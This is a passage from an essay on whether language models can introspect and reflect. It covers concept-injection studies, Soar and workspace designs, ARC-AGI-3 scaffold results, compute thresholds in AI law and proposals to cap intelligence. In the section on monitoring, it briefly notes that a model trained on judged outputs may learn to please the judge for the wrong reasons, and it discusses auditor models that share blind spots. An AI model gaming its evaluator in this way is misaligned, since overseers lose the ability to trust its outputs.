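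Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, planted concepts in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed an earlier exchange, then removed them before asking whether a concept had been planted. Planting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, planting a concept raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The document hadn't simply taught the model to claim introspection, since the probability stayed low when no concept was planted. Signs of detection were strong in the later layers but faded in the last few, just before the answer.

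The same document helped a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters but harmed a Llama model with 70 billion, whose accuracy fell from 75% to 38%. Without the document, the Llama model beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was at chance. With it, the smaller model won by about 70% to 38%. Testing several sizes with a single prompt may therefore measure how well that prompt suits each model.

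Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found more access to content than Lederman and Mahowald did. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose from a list of nine concepts, its internal activity almost always pointed to "programming" when that was the planted concept, but never to "cats" or "bread" when those were planted. Lederman and Mahowald object that planting a concept makes the model more likely to produce the corresponding word, whether or not it recognises the planting.

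### Reading and controlling internal activity

Planting concepts in a model puts it in an unusual state, so Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models could report their ordinary activity. They picked a direction in the space of a model's activity, such as the one that best separates morally good sentences from bad ones. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where the model's activity fell along that direction, then showed the model many labelled examples and asked it to label a new sentence. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved as it saw more examples. It did best when the direction had a clear meaning, but stayed well below what an ideal observer of its activity could achieve. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

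Lindsey points out that a model could do this by detecting what the labelled sentences have in common, without monitoring its own activity. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this objection. It repeats the reporting task on Gemma and Llama models, then alters the internal state directly and finds that the reports change with it.

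Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their own activity by imitating one of the labels. The effect was strong when a model wrote its own sentence and weaker when the sentence was fixed. The effect generally grew with model size in the Llama and Qwen families, which is one of the clearest size trends in this research.

Aoki and colleagues doubt that this is control of an internal state. The examples show any reader what the target is, so a model can succeed by thinking of good or bad deeds in the usual way. In their stricter test, the model had to write the same neutral sentence 50 times. After each attempt it received a score based on its internal activity, such as how positive that activity was, but it never learned what the score measured. Some runs rewarded positive activity, some rewarded negative, and some gave random scores.

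On neutral sentences from film reviews, the activity drifted towards the positive in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. If models could control the activity, it should have moved in opposite directions under opposite rewards. Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects across four models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, but these were small and inconsistent. The trend with size may therefore reflect a better grasp of the examples, much as larger models in Song and colleagues' experiment gave better answers about grammar without introspection.

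The stricter test may be too demanding, though. Ji-An and colleagues note that people who learn to control their brain activity usually train for hours or days while their synapses change, whereas a model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation. Lindsey found that every model he tried, when told to think about a word such as "aquariums", could hold it in its activity while copying out an unrelated sentence. Whether he told a model to think about the word or not to think about it usually made a larger difference in the less capable models.

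### What each stage of training contributes

To find where the ability to notice planted concepts comes from, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1, a model with 32 billion parameters whose developers publish copies from every stage of training. Its size and architecture stayed the same throughout. After the initial training, it raised many false alarms, and the next stage, in which it learned to imitate good answers, didn't help. It could first tell whether a concept had been planted after preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one.

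They then retrained the imitation-stage model in several ways and scored each version by its true detection rate minus its false alarm rate. Preference training scored 14.4 percentage points, imitating only the better answers scored −13.5, and preference training with the better and worse answers shuffled scored about zero. Extra practice alone was therefore not enough, and the contrast between good and bad answers mattered. The training pairs did not need to include any particular subject.

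Macar and colleagues traced the ability in Gemma to two groups of internal features. One group promotes the answer "no" by default. The other responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the first, which lets the model answer "yes". The initial network lacks this circuit. To detect disturbances without raising false alarms, a model needs a default "no" that evidence can overturn.

But later training can also hide the ability. Assistants often learn to deny that they have thoughts or internal states. Macar and colleagues produced the jump from 10.8% to 63.8% in the table by removing Gemma's internal direction responsible for refusals. Training one small addition to the finished model raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. A model's statement that it can't look inside itself may therefore be as much a product of training as an eloquent description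 of its inner life would be.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. They also trained a simple external classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activity. Early in a 32-billion-parameter model's training as a text predictor, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, exactly chance. By the end of that training, before any training as an assistant, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

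This is consistent with Macar and colleagues' results, because a model that says yes too readily will fail a yes-or-no test but can still pick the most likely of nine sentences. So models can learn in initial training to report where a disturbance happened, but they seem to need later training to decide whether one happened at all.

In this case the architecture supplies the information, which is present before any training, and the model learns to report it through training. The classifier was right 37.2% of the time in the untrained network. With a weaker disturbance, it scored 30.5% in the 32-billion-parameter model and 27.6% in a 7-billion-parameter one, so size made little difference before training. A transformer's attention carries traces of earlier activity forward even when its parameters are random. When Rubin and colleagues blocked attention to the disturbed sentence in a related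 experiment, the traces vanished.

Rubin and colleagues warn that such an obvious trace makes the task easy. A model that can identify which sentence someone disturbed may still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer, and sapience needs access to those reasons. All the language models in these experiments are transformers, so the results don't show whether a recurrent model would know more about itself than an ordinary one of the same size. The failure to predict film reviews is some reason to think it might, since a model that can run more steps before answering could simulate more of its own behaviour.

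## Building AI systems that can reflect

Language models acquire some access to their own states through training, but the ability is patchy and nobody designed it. Engineers can also build the parts of reflection deliberately, either in the network or in the scaffold around it. The scaffold counts as architecture here because the question is whether the whole system can reflect. Two systems can therefore have different architectures even if they contain the same language model.

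Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gives one of the most detailed early designs. He describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another. The design has five levels (code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation), each built on the one below. Yudkowsky suggests that the right parts, even in primitive form, might work together as "a complete but imbecilic mind". This resembles the idea of a small, well-organised mind, though he adds that even a primitive mind could need a tremendous amount of functional complexity.

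Language models, which are general-purpose neural networks, learned to converse from text before anyone had built the rest of the system Yudkowsky described. He had thought that real conversation with people might come late, after the lower levels were working, and that stand-alone methods such as neural networks were no substitute for a complete system. He could still be right about what reflection requires, since a language model without a scaffold lacks several of the parts on his list.

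### Memory and learning after deployment

A mind needs to remember its reasons to reconsider them, so Soar keeps an episodic memory. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) explains that Soar stores snapshots of its working memory in order and retrieves the one that best matches a cue. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) points out that a program needs such a record because information about what each part is doing now doesn't include the history of the program's reasoning. A retrieved episode can include that history, so the program can review how it reached a decision.

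Language agents store their memories as ordinary text. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes agents that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. The language model gives each new memory an importance score. When an agent has to act, the scaffold ranks its memories by a weighted sum of importance, recency and relevance, and passes only the top ones to the model. The agents also "reflect". The model generates questions about recent events, such as what a relationship means to the agent, and stores its answers as new memories.

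This helped the agents generalise from experience, but a stored answer might not describe what really caused the agent's actions, because the model writes it from a text record, much as a biographer might.

Soar can also learn new skills while it runs, because it stores its solutions as rules. This let one Soar agent learn from a person's instructions how to carry out commands with unfamiliar verbs. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the Smallville agents learn only by adding text for the model to read later. That text can change an agent's plans, but it probably won't replace practice at a difficult skill.

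Some AI systems adapt while they solve puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with open-source systems that run offline. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test for the year's progress, though neither shows that a system can examine its own reasons.

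### Monitoring one's own reasoning

In Soar, monitoring begins when the program's rules don't determine what to do next. The program creates a "substate" in working memory that records why it is stuck. There it can reason about the problem and try out hypothetical situations without losing track of the real one. ACT-R, a rival architecture that the psychologist John Anderson developed to model human thought, keeps no such record.

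The two programs also differ in how much they can consider at once. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that Soar puts no limit on the number of items in working memory, while ACT-R confines them to buffers. This extra room isn't the source of Soar's advantage in monitoring, because an ACT-R with larger buffers would still have no record of why it was stuck.

A program that starts a review only when it reaches an impasse can miss a mistaken rule that it applies with high confidence, because the rule never causes an impasse. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* suggests making the state of every module visible in working memory, so that other signals could also start a review.

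Johnson and colleagues take a broader view of monitoring, in which a wise reasoner has to seek missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and notice when a strategy has produced a bad result. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist has to choose between trusting her own judgment and trusting a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, and knowing more cardiology wouldn't settle the choice.

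There are several proposals for building reflection into AI. Checkpoints inside a network could measure its uncertainty and make it try again or seek outside verification whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. A separate "auditor" model could search the reasoning for contradictions. The system could also require several independently trained models to debate an answer before giving it.

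These are mostly proposals, and each depends on an ability the system might lack. A confidence threshold is useful only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and tests of language models have found a modest link between confidence and accuracy. An auditor trained on much the same text as the model it checks may have the same blind spots.

Training is also difficult because developers usually reward a model for its outputs, and it may learn to please a judge for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then to act accordingly.

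### Deciding what to think about next

Monitoring achieves little unless it can redirect thought. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the sentence "This sentence is false". If it's true, it must be false, and vice versa, so a program that mechanically follows each implication will never stop. He imagines a mind that notices its thoughts repeating, sorts them into two kinds, works out that each kind leads to the other, and gives up on the question. To do this, it needs access to its recent thoughts, the ability to generalise about them, and a way for that generalisation to interrupt its reasoning.

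Yudkowsky admitted that nobody would know whether this worked until someone tried it. A language model can now explain the paradox without getting stuck, but it was trained on many explanations of it, so a fair test would use a loop that nobody has written about.

### A model of oneself

Yudkowsky also asks when an AI could legitimately say "I". He imagines a system called Aisa that keeps track of its own methods. At first it only notices which method it is using. Later it can predict when it will use a method and how well the method will work. Finally, it uses those predictions to give more computing power to the methods that help.

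By then Aisa has a useful model of something called Aisa, but it may not know that it *is* Aisa. Yudkowsky recalls Douglas Lenat, who led the CYC project, saying something similar about his own program. Yudkowsky answers that modelling oneself has to make a practical difference, as it does in planning. The first step of a three-step plan is worth taking only if the other two will follow. When Aisa predicts that it will take the second step itself, it is also making a decision, which it isn't doing when it forecasts that another system will take that step.

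So far, researchers have shown only part of this in language models. After special training, some models can predict their own behaviour better than another model can. This ability is like the middle stage of Aisa's development, but it falls short of using a self-model to improve how one thinks.

### A shared workspace

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini turn workspace theory into four requirements. A system needs modules that work in parallel, and their contents must compete to enter a workspace. Both the modules and the current state of the workspace must influence that competition. The workspace must also process its contents, partly to make them more coherent, and send the results back to enough of the modules.

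The Smallville agents don't meet workspace theory's conditions for consciousness, because everything they perceive, believe or plan goes into one long memory file without competing for entry. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would replace that file with separate modules for perceptions, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. At regular intervals, a scoring function would choose 50 items that could enter a central workspace: the 10 most striking perceptions and the 40 highest-ranking beliefs, desires and plans. This requires no change to the language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the resulting agent would be conscious if workspace theory is correct.

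Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini didn't build this agent, so its value for reflection is unknown. The design could help by bringing together a plan and a belief that counts against it. They also cite a 1979 experiment in which Ellen Langer and Lois Imber labelled some people "Assistants" and told them they were bad at a coding task. The Assistants did as well as people labelled "Bosses" while they performed the task consciously, but worse once it had become automatic. The workspace theorist Bernard Baars took this as evidence that people need conscious access to their own performance to correct misleading feedback about it.

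Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't think a workspace has to be small. They argue that if a person's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, that person would surely still be conscious. If they're right, the important feature of a workspace is the competition for entry, not the number of items it can hold.

### One model, two scaffolds

The best evidence for treating the scaffold as part of the architecture comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize released in March 2026. It puts a system into a simple turn-based game with no instructions or stated goal, and the system has to work out the rules by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula used at launch, which compares the AI with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

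level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI scores 1%. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes two setups that use the same model parameters. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, it also keeps its internal reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations.

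| OpenAI model | Without retained reasoning | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. The GPT-5.6 figures aren't quite comparable with the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI ran the higher-scoring test itself, and the official setup at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

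Memory helped GPT-6 Astra more than extra thinking did. In the standard setup, going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points, while letting the model keep its reasoning at medium effort added 60. Keeping the reasoning also cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $19,000. GPT-6.2 Sol with retained reasoning beat the more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra without it. If price is a rough guide to size, a smaller model with better memory beat a larger one.

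But a good scaffold can't replace a good model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with retained reasoning, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored over 98%. The adapted setup also both keeps the reasoning and condenses the history, so these results don't show how much each change contributed to the gain. OpenAI may also have trained its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, in which case the standard setup puts them at a disadvantage by making them play from notes alone.

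GPT-6.2 Astra could have scored 70.3% without failing any games. Because the formula squares the ratio, a system that finished every level but took 19% more actions than the person would score about 70%.

Chollet considers the adapted setup fair because OpenAI didn't develop its settings for this test and offers them to all its customers. He objects to scaffolds that contain knowledge about the test. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made scaffold and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the intelligence in that scaffold presumably came from its designers.

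Even a perfect score is weak evidence of sapience. The games respond to every action, so a player can correct a belief about the game without asking why it held that belief. Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans* that ARC Prize itself says a score close to the maximum wouldn't prove AGI. Mowshowitz credits GPT-6.2 Astra with "very high intelligence" but "very low wisdom", since it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. He relies on users' reactions and his own judgment rather than a controlled test, but his assessment is what one would expect if a model can be good at solving problems without having good judgment.

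### Current bets

Scaling is still the main bet. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Better scaffolds are compatible with scaling, because a larger model may make better use of the same memory.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doesn't think larger language models will be enough for human-level AI. He proposes a world model instead, which learns how things behave and can predict the results of an action before the system takes it. His design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this to more abstract kinds of cause and effect.

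The main argument for a new design is that people learn quickly. A Florida teenager can get a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles and billions more in simulation. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning to see and move. GPT-6 Astra's results also weaken the claim that language models can't form world models. ARC Prize found that it described unfamiliar grid games as compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them, although these games are far simpler than a street.

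Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks the field is now short of new ideas, but that researchers will still need a lot of computing power to test them.

Chollet has long argued that language models mostly recombine patterns from their training. His company, Ndea, combines neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a few examples. Language models have since succeeded on his tests, which counts against a strong version of his criticism. But models that answered directly did badly, and later ones succeeded by reasoning at length before answering, so he was at least right that the earlier models lacked something.

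Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, has made the proposal closest to a small, well-organised mind. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed a "cognitive core" of about a billion parameters that would keep a model's methods of thinking and look up most facts elsewhere. He thinks today's models are so large partly because they memorise a lot of poor-quality internet text.

This fits the evidence that reasoning skills take less storage than facts. Separating the two may be the hard part, because knowledge also helps a mind notice bad reasons. Someone who knows no medicine may not realise which symptom to look up.

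People sometimes infer that if AI needs a new design, human-level AI must be far off. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagrees in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for something is about as long as the wait so far. If T years have passed since the last comparable advance, one version of the rule gives this chance of another within x years:

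chance = x / (T + x)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. He adds that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years mainly because companies had to build up computing power, which they now have.

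Lindy's Law is a crude guide, especially when it relies on a single past gap. An advance as important as the transformer also might not enable reflection. But Alexander doesn't need precise dates to argue that "language models aren't enough" doesn't imply "not for decades".

### Laws that measure training compute

Two AI laws apply their strictest rules to models trained with a lot of computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Training compute is a measure of size, but it depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text.

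The table compares some small systems with a large one. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that took a little over four hours to train and test on one high-end chip. The last small system is hypothetical and is based on Steven Byrnes's claim that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI.

| System | Approximate training operations | Over the EU threshold? | Over California's? |
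|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant's puzzle solver | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ at most | No | No |
| 7 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Byrnes's graphics card, running for 20 years | 5 × 10²² | No | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Cognizant's network can only solve puzzles, so nobody needs to regulate it as a frontier model. Byrnes's system would be a serious problem for these laws because it could be as capable as a person while using less than a hundredth of the computing power needed to trigger the EU's presumption.

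Ordinary progress can have a similar effect. If the densing law continues to hold, a model built a year after one just over California's threshold could match it with about a twelfth of the parameters. If the newer model trained on the same amount of text, it would fall just below both thresholds. In practice, small models often train on more text, so training compute would fall more slowly.

Distillation can also keep a model under the threshold, because a small model can benefit from the computing power used to train the model it learns from. California counts modifications to an existing model, but a new model that only learns from another's answers may not be a modification. Neither threshold captures gains from a better scaffold, which adds nothing to the training total. GPT-6 Astra's score, for example, rose by 36 to 60 points at the same level of effort when it could keep its reasoning.

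Training compute still has practical advantages. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can test the finished model, and regulators can use it to identify the few companies that can afford the largest runs. It works reasonably well as a first filter as long as the most dangerous models are also among the most expensive to train. A strict limit, however, would give developers an incentive to find more compact designs.

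Lawmakers can add other triggers. The European Commission may designate a model below the threshold based on its benchmark results, number of users and other features. California reserves some duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but a small company could also build a dangerous model.

Companies already use triggers based on capability. Goldstuck reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Partly for this reason, the company has restricted some of the model's strongest hacking functions. A capability trigger could also apply to a small model, but regulators would have to specify the scaffold. For example, a rule that applied above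 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would exempt GPT-6.2 Astra in one setup and cover it in the other.

### Proposals to cap intelligence

In October 2026 some people in the industry were considering a more direct limit, a cap on how intelligent future systems can become. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several speakers at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, said such a cap may be necessary. The speakers gave few details, and the conference rules prevented Newton from naming them.

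Newton describes several possible limits. Governments or companies could restrict the use of advanced models in AI research, or stop companies from deploying models above a certain level of ability. They could also limit a system's computing power and the number of copies of itself it can run. Limits on running systems would cover small models, which training thresholds miss even though thousands of copies could do a great deal of work.

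But nobody can enforce such a cap yet. Newton argues that no single company or country could impose one, and that the US government opposes the idea. A cap would also need a definition of intelligence. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no neutral way to rank minds on one scale, regulators would have to choose particular abilities to limit, such as hacking or designing new AI systems. They could leave other abilities, such as chemistry or French, unrestricted.

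### Moral status and size

Size is also a poor guide to whether an AI system matters morally for its own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that many philosophers think only a conscious being can have wellbeing. If workspace theory is right, an engineer could make a system conscious by rearranging its scaffold, without adding any parameters. The being with moral status would then be the whole agent, and the same language model could also run inside other systems that had no moral status.

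Counting neurons doesn't give a sensible ranking of animals. If moral weight were proportional to total neurons, an elephant would count for about three people, but if only cortical neurons mattered, it would count for about a third of a person. Counting parameters in AI models raises a further problem, because a model with 7 billion parameters may hold thousands of conversations at once, and its parameter count doesn't show whether that amounts to one possible subject or thousands.

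Ignoring size completely would be just as strange. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that about five artificial neurons could come close to meeting their own requirements for consciousness. Two would sense the world, two would form the workspace and one would move a robot's limb. Few people would worry about switching such a system off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suspect that consciousness may have a further requirement, such as the capacity to think, act as an agent or have a point of view, which a system this small would probably lack.

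Size can be evidence about moral status in extreme cases, because a handful of neurons can't hold a rich model of anything. It is much less useful for comparing a 7-billion-parameter AI model with a trillion-parameter one. For that comparison, it would be better to ask what the whole system remembers, whether it represents its own states, and whether anything can go well or badly for it. The last question is about sentience, which a system might lack even if it were very good at examining its reasons.
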